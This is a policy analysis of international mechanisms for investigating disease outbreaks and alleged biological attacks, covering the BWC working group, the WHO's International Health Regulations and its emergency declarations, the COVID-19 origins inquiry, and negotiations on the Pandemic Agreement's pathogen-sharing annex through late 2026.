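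In October 2026 Russia, China, Iran and 15 other countries asked for a review of the UN Secretary-General's investigation mechanism, whose core rules date from 1989 and 1990, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). An update sounds reasonable because genetic analysis has changed enormously since then, though experts revised the technical annexes in 2007. The danger is that governments would use a review to limit the mechanism's best feature, the Secretary-General's freedom to act without their permission.

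These arrangements are poorly suited to a new disease of unknown origin. The WHO investigates outbreaks as health matters, while the Secretary-General's mechanism investigates alleged attacks. If an unexplained pneumonia appears near a laboratory, a government that asks the Secretary-General to investigate is in effect accusing another of using a weapon.

NTI has proposed a Joint Assessment Mechanism to fill this gap. A small permanent team, probably in the Secretary-General's office, would bring together health and security experts to work out whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate. The team could start with genetic sequences, case reports and other data available remotely, then visit the site if the host government agreed. A government might be more willing to admit a team that had not prejudged the cause.

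The Soviet Union would almost certainly have kept NTI's proposed team out of Sverdlovsk, and the decisive evidence, the victims' addresses and tissue, was inside the city. Today the team could at least ask for the germ's genetic sequence, and a refusal would itself be informative. The proposal would be most useful where a government is unsure what happened in its own territory, or has nothing to hide and wants to show it. UN members have not adopted it.

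### The working group in late 2026

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when a review conference of the parties created a working group to strengthen the convention. The group, which decides by consensus, missed its target of finishing in 2025. At the annual meeting that December, diplomats could not agree on a program of work or rules of procedure, and they closed the meeting on the first of its three planned days.

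The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposes modest changes. It would create one body to review new science and another to promote cooperation, and expand the support unit from four posts to seven. On verification, it would set up another working group to consider mandatory declarations, on-site checks, investigations and possibly an agency. That group would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032, 60 years after the treaty opened for signature.

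By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). A United Nations transcript shows them accepting a Dutch compromise on what the verification talks would cover. The percentage overstates the delegates' progress because all the agreed passages are provisional until the whole report is adopted, and the remaining text includes the hardest questions.

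One disagreement is whether the new bodies should themselves decide only by consensus. Another is over trade in biological equipment, where importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals to sell and exporters want to keep the final say. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected to the general direction of the report in recent sessions. The United States has raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification.

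The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and has five days to finish. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week, so that the 2027 review conference could adopt the recommendations. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned them in August that the process could implode without an agreement. A few delegates are already asking whether another forum would work better. CBW Events suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which covers the use of biological weapons, so better investigations of alleged attacks could be set up under it. The Protocol has no article on peaceful cooperation, so delegates would not have to balance a science body against a cooperation body.

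## The International Health Regulations in practice

If a germ escaped from a laboratory, or someone released it on purpose, doctors would probably notice it first, as a cluster of patients with an unexplained illness. Governments must report such clusters to the WHO under its International Health Regulations, which cover any disease that could cross borders, whatever its source. The regulations have 197 parties, more than any of the weapons treaties.

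### Bound unless they object

By the 1990s the older health regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. SARS, a new lung disease that went on to kill nearly 800 people, appeared in southern China in late 2002. China did not report it to the WHO for about three months, which broke no rule because SARS was not on the list. The World Health Assembly adopted the present regulations in May 2005, and they took effect in June 2007.

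Under the WHO's constitution, health regulations need no ratification and bind every member that does not object by a deadline. This rule made the regulations almost universal within two years, but it also bound governments that had made no plans to carry them out.

Governments have three main duties. They must assess reports of urgent health events within 48 hours. If an event may be an international emergency, they must notify the WHO within 24 hours of that assessment, through an office that can be reached at any time. They also had to build "core capacities", such as laboratories, disease surveillance and emergency plans, within five years.

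The work on capacities has gone badly. The deadline was June 2012, and governments could extend it to 2016. By November 2014, 64 states said they had finished, 81 had asked for more time and 48 had not answered. No state was penalized. Governments still score themselves each year, and 191 did so in 2025 (Ramakrishnan, *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO’s Work in Health Emergencies*, 2026). Outside experts evaluate only the countries that volunteer, as the United States did in 2016 (KFF, *The International Health Regulations and the U.S*, 2024).

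### The reporting test applied to one outbreak

Annex 2 of the regulations sets out which events officials must report. They must report even a single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new type of human influenza. For any other event, they must do so if they answer yes to at least two of four questions.

An outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo shows how the test works. On 5 May 2026 the WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area in Ituri province.

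| Question in Annex 2 | What the early reports showed | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the health impact serious? | High mortality; four health workers had died within four days | Yes |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Nobody knew the cause | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Heavy traffic through the area; Ituri borders Uganda and South Sudan | Probably |
| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Other countries had imposed them in past Ebola outbreaks, but nobody yet knew that this was Ebola | Unclear |

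Two of the answers were already yes, so the event was reportable before anyone had identified the virus. The first 20 samples from one affected district tested negative because the standard Ebola test cannot detect the Bundibugyo virus, the rare species causing the illness. If the rule had required a positive laboratory result, these negatives would have misled officials.

If national officials also heard of the deaths on 5 May, they had until 7 May to assess them and until 8 May to notify. A rapid response team carried out its in-depth investigation on 13 May, and a laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed the virus on 15 May. On 16 May, by its own account, the WHO was still following up with Congo and Uganda about the official notification (WHO (2026)).

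The late formal notification probably did little harm, since the WHO had known of the deaths since 5 May. The earlier delay in recognising the outbreak mattered more. The first known patient fell ill in late April, but Reuters' *Ebola likely circulating in Congo for 2 months* (2026) reported that the WHO later thought the outbreak had begun around March. A requirement to report within 24 hours does not help while local clinics are mistaking the disease for something else.

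### Rumors, verification and the alarm

The WHO may use reports from any source, so it does not have to wait for governments to report an outbreak. It also runs or helps run systems that scan the world's media for signs of outbreaks. PAHO (2024), the WHO's regional office for the Americas, describes one that Canada's public health agency developed with the WHO and now manages.

Before acting on a rumor, the WHO must ask the government concerned to verify it. The government has 24 hours to send a first reply and whatever information it has. In 2025 the WHO assessed 472 events and found 396 to be real. It sent governments 255 verification requests, and 61% received an answer within a day. Ramakrishnan complains that the WHO does not explain, in its report on the regulations, what happened to the other 100 or so.

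The WHO also offers to help assess the outbreak, on site if necessary. If the government declines, the most the WHO can do is tell other countries what it knows. Otherwise, it generally keeps a government's report confidential from other states until there is an emergency, confirmed international spread or a need for immediate controls, which gives governments a little more reason to report early.

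The Director-General alone decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern. The event must be extraordinary, endanger other states through the spread of disease and potentially need a coordinated response. The Director-General first consults the affected government. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, a committee of outside experts advises the Director-General, who can then declare the emergency over the government's objection. Few agency heads have as much freedom. The IAEA's director general, for example, needs a Board vote before the agency can find a state in non-compliance.

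The declaration requires very little of states. It lets the Director-General issue temporary recommendations on matters such as screening travelers, but the regulations define these as "non-binding advice" (WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024)), and they lapse after three months unless renewed. A state that hides an outbreak faces no fines or trade sanctions, and a dispute between two states goes to arbitration only if both agree.

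### How quickly the alarm has sounded

The WHO declared eight emergencies before the latest amendments took effect in 2025. The table compares four of them with the one in 2026.

| Outbreak | Outbreak reported | Emergency declared | Days between | Reported deaths by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 18 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 7 | About 60, mostly unconfirmed |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 | About 960 |
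| Ebola, eastern Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 | Nearly 1,700 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 | 170 |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo), Congo and Uganda | 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 | About 80, mostly unconfirmed |

In 2009 the regulations worked much as their drafters had intended. The United States notified the WHO the day after finding a new influenza virus in a second California child. Five days later, Canadian scientists found the same virus in samples from Mexico, and the WHO declared an international emergency within two days. Most cases turned out to be mild, and critics accused the WHO of raising a false alarm. In 2010 the British Medical Journal reported that drug companies had paid some of the experts behind the WHO's influenza guidance. Critics also objected to the WHO's secrecy, which was fair, since it had withheld the names of its emergency committee.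 The charge of a false alarm was much weaker, given later estimates that the virus killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year.

The WHO was mostly responsible for the delay in West Africa. Guinea's outbreak was public knowledge in March 2014, and in June the charity Médecins Sans Frontières said the epidemic was out of control. In emails from the same month, obtained by the Associated Press, WHO officials worried that declaring an emergency could anger the affected countries and hurt their economies. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,300 people.

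The expert committee was slow again during the Ebola outbreak in eastern Congo. It advised against declaring an emergency three times, the last after the virus had reached Uganda, partly because it feared that other governments would respond by closing borders. WHO's *Ebola Virus Disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* records that the Director-General declared an emergency only after the committee's fourth meeting. The regulations do not direct the committee to consider how governments might overreact. A 2020 study by Lucia Mullen and colleagues found that these emergency committees had applied the criteria inconsistently.

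### COVID-19

On 31 December 2019 the WHO's office in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. Media-scanning systems detected reports of the cases the same day. The WHO asked China for verification on 1 January and received details of 44 cases on 3 January, after the 24-hour limit for a reply. A cluster of severe pneumonia with no known cause is serious and unusual, so Annex 2 required China to report it without waiting for a request.

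More important information came even later. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by the first days of January, but the sequence became public only on 11 January. China confirmed on 20 January that the disease was spreading between people. The emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and split roughly evenly, and the Director-General waited until 30 January to declare an international emergency. By then there were 7,818 confirmed cases, 82 of them outside China.

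The independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 concluded that the WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January, eight days before it did. A week's delay could matter a great deal at that stage. Shengjie Lai and colleagues used a model to estimate in *Nature* (2020) that China would have had 66% fewer cases by the end of February if it had introduced its controls one week earlier, and 95% fewer if it had done so three weeks earlier. These estimates are for China's controls, which did not depend on the WHO's declaration.

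An earlier declaration might have changed little outside China. The panel called February 2020 a lost month because most governments did not prepare even after the WHO declared an emergency. The WHO could not make them prepare or make China answer its questions. It also needed China's agreement to send a team to Wuhan, and an international mission reached China only in mid-February.

### Do countries report sooner than they used to?

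*Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (Emily Chan and colleagues, 2010) measured delays in 281 outbreaks that the WHO had verified. Between 1996 and 2009, the median time from the start of an outbreak to its discovery fell from 29.5 days to 13.5, and the median time until the public heard of it fell from 40 days to 19.

The regulations probably deserve little credit for this improvement. It began a decade before they took effect, and over the same years the internet made outbreaks easier to notice and harder to hide. Countries have also continued to report outbreaks late. In 2020 the Director-General told the World Health Assembly that many countries had not done enough to inform the WHO about outbreaks, according to Down To Earth's *Countries don't report disease outbreaks soon enough*.

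Governments have a financial reason not to report outbreaks. India lost well over $1 billion in trade and tourism after it reported plague in 1994. When South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021, Britain and other countries stopped flights within about two days, and the South African government complained that it was being punished for its good laboratories. The regulations are meant to protect countries that report by limiting the restrictions other countries may impose on them.

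### Travel bans against the WHO's advice

Under Article 43, a government may go further than the WHO recommends, but the extra measures must rest on scientific evidence and restrict travel no more than necessary. If they significantly interfere with traffic, for example by refusing entry, the government must explain them to the WHO within 48 hours. The WHO can ask the government to reconsider the measures but cannot make it lift them.

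Governments have often ignored these limits. During the West African epidemic the WHO advised against general travel bans. Wendy Rhymer and Rick Speare (2017) found that about three in ten countries exceeded or disregarded its travel recommendations. Infection Control Today reported that the emergency committee complained in 2015 that 34 countries still had disproportionate measures in place. Roojin Habibi and colleagues wrote in *The Lancet* in February 2020 that dozens of countries had imposed travel restrictions over the new coronavirus, and that about two-thirds of those countries had not reported the restrictions to the WHO.

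The WHO's advice against travel bans was not always right either. Matteo Chinazzi and colleagues (2020) estimated that the travel ban around Wuhan delayed the epidemic in the rest of mainland China by only three to five days, but cut the number of cases exported abroad by nearly 80% until mid-February. Countries could gain a lot by using the extra weeks to prepare. New Zealand closed its border, eliminated the virus for long periods and vaccinated most adults before the virus spread widely. Few countries could have copied this, and the case for bans is much weaker for Ebola, which spreads mainly through contact with people who are visibly ill. But after 2020, governments are unlikely to accept that border closures never work.

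### Did prepared countries do better?

The United States and the United Kingdom had some of the highest COVID-19 death tolls among rich countries, although the 2019 Global Health Security Index had ranked them first and second. The index is a private ranking based partly on the core capacities, and if these capacities matter, countries with higher scores should have suffered less.

Thomas Bollyky, Joseph Dieleman and colleagues (2022) examined infection and fatality rates in 177 countries and found no meaningful link between those rates and either the index or the scores that outside experts give under the regulations. Trust was a better predictor, and countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections.

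These comparisons are flawed because well-prepared countries tend to count their deaths more fully and have older populations. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) used excess deaths, which include those that no doctor attributed to the virus, and adjusted for age. They found that higher scores on the index were associated with lower mortality. Some of them had helped build the index, which is a reason for caution, but their method addresses the two most obvious problems. The most likely explanation is that laboratories and plans help, but the index doesn't measure whether political leaders will use them.

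### The 2024 amendments

The World Health Assembly adopted amendments to the regulations by consensus on 1 June 2024. Negotiators moved more ambitious ideas into the separate Pandemic Agreement or dropped them.

The most visible change is a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". A communicable disease qualifies if it meets the conditions for an ordinary emergency and four more. It must be spreading widely in several countries, overwhelming their health systems and seriously disrupting society or trade, or be at high risk of doing each of these. It must also need rapid international action by whole governments. In either kind of emergency, the Director-General can issue the same kind of temporary recommendations, but not binding orders.

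Each state must also name a national authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. A new committee of all the parties will oversee implementation, and Think Global Health says it will evaluate and support cooperation between states. Its mandate describes it as consultative and non-punitive, so it is less of an enforcement body than the IAEA's Board. A financing mechanism is supposed to help poorer countries find money for their capacities, but no state has to pay a fixed amount into it. The WHO must now help countries get fair access to vaccines, drugs and tests during an emergency.

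A smaller change may matter more than these. If a state refuses help with a dangerous outbreak, the regulations now say that the WHO "should" share what it knows with other countries, where the old text said "may". A Director-General who wants to go public can cite that wording when a powerful government objects.

### Which states refused, and why

The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for most countries. Governments had until 19 July to reject them, though four that had rejected an earlier change to these deadlines had until March 2026. Eleven states rejected the amendments and two entered reservations, according to Ramakrishnan. The United States, Italy and Israel were among the 11. States that reject the amendments are still bound by the older text.

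The American refusal reversed the position of the Biden administration, which had supported the amendments (*The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, 2024). The Trump administration sent its rejection one day before the deadline, saying that the amendments expanded the WHO's role and that the public had not had enough say in them (Aboulenein (2025), in *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*). Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, added that they threatened American sovereignty and could lead to lockdowns and censorship, according to the campaign group C-Fam's *U.S. Rejects International Health Regulations Championed by Biden, With Italy and Israel*.

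The worries about sovereignty and lockdowns have little support in the text, which calls the WHO's recommendations non-binding and affirms each state's right to make its own health laws. The WHO can recommend a lockdown but not order one. The worry about censorship has more basis, because the amendments list "addressing misinformation and disinformation" among the capacities that states must develop. A government could meet that duty by publishing accurate figures, but it could also use it to justify silencing critics.

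### The first emergency under the new rules

The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared the Bundibugyo outbreak an emergency on 17 May 2026, two days after the laboratory confirmed the virus. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists the reasons, including two infected travelers in Kampala with no apparent link to each other and signs that there were many more cases than had been reported. It was the first time a Director-General had declared an emergency before convening the expert committee, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026).

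The 2005 text already let the Director-General declare an emergency without the committee if the affected governments agreed, as Congo and Uganda did, so this speed was not due to the amendments. Tedros had never used that option before, perhaps because sharing the decision with experts gave him some protection from critics.

He also found that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency, and he reached the same conclusion in August, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). By then the epidemic was growing fast, but almost entirely within one country, so it did not meet the condition of wide spread in several states, and the new level of alarm remains untested.

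The recommendations of 22 May advised against suspending flights or refusing entry to travelers from the affected countries (WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026)). The United States, which had left the WHO in January, had barred travelers from Congo, Uganda and South Sudan within days of the declaration, although South Sudan had no confirmed cases. Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same three countries for 90 days, citing the football World Cup. Völkerrechtsblog argues that such blanket measures are hard to reconcile with Article 43 and discourage governments from reporting the next outbreak. This seems right, especially since Tedros had publicly thanked both affected governments for their frankness.

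The epidemic in Congo spread despite the early alarm. On 21 May health workers could follow up only 21% of the people known to have been exposed, because of fighting and roadblocks (WHO (2026)). By 24 November Congo had reported more than 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths (Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026)). Only the West African epidemic has been larger. Over three weeks in the autumn, 452 of 720 deaths occurred outside treatment centers (WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026)), which suggests that many patients were still infecting relatives at home.

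When the committee met in August, Uganda, which had received the same alarm and advice, had detected no new cases since 16 July. Kenya and Nigeria also had cases, but by mid-November both were counting down to the end of their outbreaks. These countries had functioning health services and far fewer cases to trace than Ituri, where there was a war. The comparison is too rough to measure the value of core capacities, but it suggests that they matter more than the date of a declaration.

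The WHO has had little chance to carry out its new duty to promote fair access to medicines, because there is no approved vaccine or treatment for this virus. In late August, Congo began giving some health workers a vaccine made for a different species of Ebola, without knowing whether it would protect them.

Funding was short before the outbreak began. Völkerrechtsblog reports that the United States had canceled about 80% of its foreign aid agency's global health awards, ending the jobs of thousands of community health workers who watched for outbreaks. The WHO's emergency workforce had shrunk by 23%. Its contingency fund, which pays for the first weeks of a response, released $29.4 million for 24 emergencies in 2025. In April 2026, a month before the alert from Mongbwalu, the fund held $17.6 million.

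## Proposals after COVID-19 for stronger health investigation and enforcement

The International Health Regulations required China to report COVID-19 but gave nobody the right to enter the country to investigate how it began. According to the WHO, the World Health Assembly asked the organization's Director-General in May 2020 to help trace the virus's animal source and how it spread to people, but he first had to negotiate the terms with China.

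### The search for the origin of COVID-19

WHO (2020) set out those terms in a final draft dated 31 July. China and the WHO had to agree on the team's members. The work would build on what Chinese scientists had already done instead of repeating it. It would start in Wuhan with hospital records, stored blood, sewage and the supply chains of the city's markets, and longer studies could follow in China or elsewhere. The planned work did not include an audit of Wuhan's laboratories, although the draft suggested testing old blood samples from laboratory workers, among other groups.

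The foreign experts arrived in January 2021, a year after the authorities closed the Huanan market, where many of the first known patients had worked or shopped. According to Health Policy Watch, China withheld the hospital records of patients from greater Wuhan. In WHO's *Press briefing by the international team* (2021), a team member said they had received plenty of data, some of it raw. In Axios' *WHO chief* (2021), Director-General Tedros said team members had told him they had difficulty getting raw data. Both statements can be true, because a team can receive many files and still lack the patient records it needs to check someone else's analysis. Fortune (2021) reported that the United States, Japan, Britain and ten other countries complained of delays and of missing original data and samples.

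The joint report, published in March 2021, called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". Tedros said the possibility needed more study, and in July the WHO proposed a second phase that would include laboratory audits. China's vice health minister, Zeng Yixin, rejected the plan, saying it defied science.

Tedros then set up a standing group of 27 scientists to advise the WHO on the origins of new pathogens. After 52 meetings, they reported in June 2025 that the available evidence best supported natural spread from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. They could not rule out a laboratory accident because they had too little information to assess it. According to WHO (2025), China had not provided hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about the work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories.

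Other governments besides China also withheld information. WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) notes that its advisers had also asked Germany and the United States for information, and that WHO had not received everything it needed. The advisers had seen no original raw data from any source. Chinese scientists had carried out one of the studies that the 2021 team recommended. They tested 43,850 blood samples given by Wuhan donors before 2020 and reported no antibodies to the virus.

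Even the advisers' cautious conclusion caused a dispute. The members from China, Russia and Cambodia asked to have their names left off the report, and a fourth member made the same request and resigned. CGTN's *China's NHC denies part of WHO panel's assessment on COVID-19 origins* (2025) reported that China's health commission rejected part of the report and complained of manipulation by "certain countries and individuals".

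A right of entry might not have settled the question either. The market closed on 1 January 2020, one day after the WHO learned of the outbreak, so even inspectors who left immediately would have missed the live animals. But they could have visited the farms that supplied the market and copied laboratory records before anyone had much time to alter them.

### Inspectors, a council and a new convention

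In April 2020 Australia's prime minister, Scott Morrison, suggested giving the WHO or another body inspectors who could enter a country quickly after an outbreak, with powers like those of weapons inspectors. Weapons inspection has been weaker in practice than his comparison suggested. The Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections have never been used, and North Korea refused a special inspection.

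Other governments gave the idea little support, and the Assembly's resolution of May 2020 did not include it. That same week China imposed tariffs of about 80% on Australian barley, and it later restricted Australian wine, coal and lobsters. China denied that these measures were connected to Australia's call for an inquiry, and it had opened the barley case in 2018. But its ambassador had warned in April that Chinese consumers might boycott Australian goods over the call. Other governments had good reason to conclude that demanding inspections could cost them trade with China.

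The same resolution led to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, chaired by Helen Clark of New Zealand and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia. In May 2021 the panel proposed that the WHO be able to investigate dangerous pathogens in any country, with access to sites and samples at short notice and visas issued to experts in advance. It also proposed that the WHO be able to publish information about an outbreak immediately, without the government's approval. The power to publish would be easier to use, because the WHO could release what it already knew even if a government refused to let inspectors in.

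The Independent Panel also proposed a Global Health Threats Council of national leaders, with representatives of civil society and business. The council would keep pandemics on leaders' agendas, publicly report which governments were falling behind, and guide a fund that could spend $5–10 billion a year on preparedness and up to $100 billion in a crisis. It would have no power to order governments to act. The UN's 2023 declaration on pandemics did not create the council.

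Johnathan Duff and colleagues went further on enforcement in *A global public health convention for the 21st century* (2021). They proposed a global body with more authority than the WHO and its own reliable funding. It would assess each country's health capacities objectively instead of relying on governments' own scores. The proposal also included incentives for states that complied and penalties, such as economic sanctions, for those that did not. It has the same weakness as Manfred Kohler's sanction clause: other governments would have to impose any sanctions at their own expense.

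### What the Pandemic Agreement contains

Negotiators began work on a pandemic treaty in early 2022. In May 2025 a committee of the Assembly approved the text by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it the next day. The table compares the treaty with the earlier proposals, using the text reproduced by "The World and Japan" Database (2025).

| Matter | Earlier proposals | Pandemic Agreement |
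|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Short-notice access to sites and samples | No right of entry; technical support for surveillance on request |
| Publication | At once, without the state's approval | No new power; the health regulations still apply |
| Compliance | Objective evaluation of each country | States monitor themselves and report; a "non-punitive" body may give non-binding advice |
| Sanctions | Economic and other penalties | None; arbitration only if the parties to a dispute agree in writing |
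| Leadership | A council of national leaders | A conference of all the parties |
| Funding | $5–10 billion a year | A mechanism to coordinate funding, with no fixed contributions |

The compliance body does not exist yet. The parties must approve it at their second conference and adopt its rules by consensus, so a single government could delay it.

The agreement addresses laboratory accidents by requiring each party to have plans that cover laboratory safety and security. Each party must do this only in line with its own law and as far as its resources allow, and no outsider checks the plans.

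Article 22 of the WHO Pandemic Agreement states that nothing in the agreement lets the WHO order a country to change its laws or policies, and gives lockdowns, vaccination mandates and travel bans as examples. The WHO had no such powers before, so the clause is mainly there to reassure people who feared it would gain them. But the clause also rules out imposing "any requirements that Parties take specific actions", which is broad enough to cover an order to open a laboratory or hand over patient records.

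### Why governments refused the stronger powers

Governments negotiated largely in private, so some of their motives can only be guessed at. It is fairly clear, however, that the states that wanted to see inside Wuhan's laboratories did not want foreign inspectors in their own. When the WHO proposed its audits in 2021, Chinese officials replied that investigators should visit Fort Detrick, the American biodefense center in Maryland, which a general right of entry would also have covered.

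In January 2022, the United States proposed a milder version as amendments to the International Health Regulations. A government would have had 48 hours to accept or refuse the WHO's help, and would have had to make "reasonable efforts" to let experts reach the relevant sites. It could still refuse access if it gave its reasons. The United States also proposed a compliance committee. African governments did not want to consider the American proposals separately from their own concerns about fairness, and in May 2022 the World Health Assembly agreed only to shorten the deadlines for future amendments. The amendments adopted in 2024 do not require governments to grant access.

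Poorer countries wanted money, technology and medicines before accepting more duties. Many new diseases emerge in the tropics, so these countries could expect a large share of the inspections, and rich countries had bought up most of the early COVID-19 vaccines. In rich countries, campaigners claimed that the treaty would let the WHO impose lockdowns, which made any mention of enforcement politically dangerous. The first full draft, in February 2023, called for procedures to deal with non-compliance, but the final text says only that the compliance body must not punish anyone. The United States, once the main advocate of access for inspectors, left the talks in January 2025.

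### Would penalties make governments report sooner?

No health treaty has fined a state for hiding an outbreak, so there is no direct evidence on whether fines would deter this. A simple calculation shows what a fine would have to do.

Suppose reporting an outbreak would cost a country $1 billion in lost trade and tourism. If it stays silent, others find out anyway with probability p, and it suffers the same loss plus a fine. Otherwise the outbreak dies out unnoticed and costs nothing. A government that considers only money will report if the fine is larger than $1 billion × (1 − p)/p. Without a fine, other countries could get the same result by paying it more than $1 billion × (1 − p) for reporting.

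| Chance of discovery | Fine needed | Compensation needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $9 billion | $900 million |
| 50% | $1 billion | $500 million |
| 90% | About $110 million | $100 million |

Fines therefore work best where an outbreak would be hard to hide. For a remote outbreak that might never be discovered, the fine would have to be enormous, and nobody could collect $9 billion from a large country or a poor one. Compensation could be much smaller, but other countries would have to pay it for every report, including false alarms. The calculation leaves out the harm a hidden outbreak does to the country itself, which is often the strongest reason to report.

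A fine can also prolong a cover-up. A government that has already hidden an outbreak for two weeks is certain to face the full fine if it confesses, but only risks the fine if it keeps quiet. To counter this, the rule would need to reduce the fine substantially for governments that confess late. A government could also avoid the fine by not testing, since it can't report what it doesn't know.

China's experience with its own officials gives some indirect evidence about punishing concealment. In 2003 it dismissed its health minister and the mayor of Beijing over the concealment of SARS, and it later tightened the law against hiding outbreaks. Yet in January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new illness. Officials feared punishment for causing alarm as well as for hiding a disease. To encourage farmers to report disease in poultry, experts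 have relied more on payment. The World Bank and its partners advised governments in 2006 to compensate farmers promptly for birds killed to control influenza, because farmers who expect no compensation may hide or sell sick flocks.

The case for penalties is strongest for conduct that is almost certain to be discovered, such as ignoring a WHO request to verify an outbreak or refusing to admit a team once the disease has spread abroad. Penalties for such conduct would not give governments a reason to stop testing. They would have applied to China's late reply in January 2020. Enforcing them would still require governments to punish a major trading partner, and Australia's experience suggests that few would be willing.

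### Pathogens in exchange for vaccines

The Pandemic Agreement relies on rewards instead, though it does not reward reporting directly. Countries would share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and in return receive some of the vaccines, drugs and tests that companies develop from them.

The idea of providing vaccines or other help in return for virus samples goes back to Indonesia, which stopped sending H5N1 bird flu samples to the WHO's laboratories around the start of 2007. It objected that foreign companies were using the samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011 WHO members adopted a framework, limited to influenza, under which manufacturers that receive pandemic flu samples promise in advance to provide vaccines or other help.

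Article 12 of the Pandemic Agreement would extend the bargain to other pathogens. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would aim to make 20% of its production available to the WHO, donating at least half of that and reserving the rest for the WHO at affordable prices. The WHO would distribute these supplies according to risk and need.

The agreement leaves the working rules, including which manufacturers count as "participating", to an annex. The hardest problem is that a company may not need a sample, because once a laboratory posts a genetic sequence on an open database, anyone can download it and design a vaccine without promising anything.

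*Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes two rival models that negotiators discussed in July 2026. Under the African countries' "federated" model, pathogen data would stay with the country that found the pathogen or with a regional center. Users would register, submit queries and receive only the results. A manufacturer would first have to sign a contract with the WHO, promising 10% of its products free and 10% at cost. The European Union's "hybrid" model would accommodate scientists' existing practice of sharing sequences on many platforms, some open to anonymous users. Samples would pass through a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, and users' duties would depend on who they were and whether there was an emergency.

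The federated model protects the bargain better but could slow research in the first days of an outbreak. Its supporters reply that a similar European system for human genetic data answers queries in about 5 to 30 minutes. Critics of the hybrid model, such as Sangeeta Shashikant of the campaign group Third World Network, say it would let companies take the data without giving anything in return.

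Knowledge Ecology International, which campaigns on access to medicines, has suggested that governments require any company that wants to register or sell a pandemic product to have a contract with the WHO, however it obtained the pathogen. This seems the best answer to the problem of open databases. As with the ozone treaty's trade limits, companies would have to accept the rules to reach their customers. But the requirement would work only if the countries with the largest markets imposed it on their own drug companies.

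### The missing annex

The Assembly had asked for the annex by May 2026. Global Health Hub Germany's *Global Health at a Crossroads* reported that states were still divided with only a few negotiating days left. The states missed the deadline, and in June the WHO appealed to them to finish in its *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026).

In September the negotiators were still discussing what a country must do when it finds a dangerous pathogen. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, reports broad agreement that the country should assess the risk, notify the WHO, release samples and sequences through approved bodies, and label them so that others could trace their use. The negotiators had not agreed to make any of these steps compulsory. Many countries, especially rich ones, wanted notification within 24 hours of identifying the pathogen. The EU worried that governments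 would otherwise keep quiet about a pathogen that posed no immediate danger. Others wanted to assess the danger first, because scientists might find such a virus in remote wildlife, with nobody at risk.

One delegate from a developing country said their country would not accept a duty to share unless companies also shared their products early in an outbreak, before it became a pandemic. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes Pakistan's argument that countries will share quickly "when they can see what comes back".

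Health Policy Watch's *Africa is Stuck Between Global Pathogen-Sharing Talks and Conflicting US Bilateral Agreements* describes separate talks in which the United States has offered some African countries renewed health aid in exchange for access to pathogens. According to a speaker at Chatham House, a London research institute, the terms require countries to hand over data within five days of detecting a pathogen, but don't guarantee them any resulting vaccine. These deals suggest that governments will promise fast reporting if someone pays for it. They also weaken the African countries' position in the Geneva talks, because American companies might get the data without signing a contract with the WHO.

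States cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement takes effect 30 days after the sixtieth ratification. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2026) calls this arrangement uncommon in international law. It reverses the two-step method of the ozone treaties. Developing countries had good reason to want this order, since they might otherwise have taken on new surveillance duties and then waited years for the vaccines. As a result, even the undisputed parts of the agreement cannot take effect until the annex is adopted.

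World leaders met at the UN on 25 September 2026 but did not end the deadlock in the negotiations. The July draft of their declaration (United Nations, 2026) only "look[ed] forward to a timely conclusion" of the negotiations and reaffirmed states' sovereignty in public health. Tedros said in November that the General Assembly had adopted the declaration and that leaders had called for the negotiations to be concluded.

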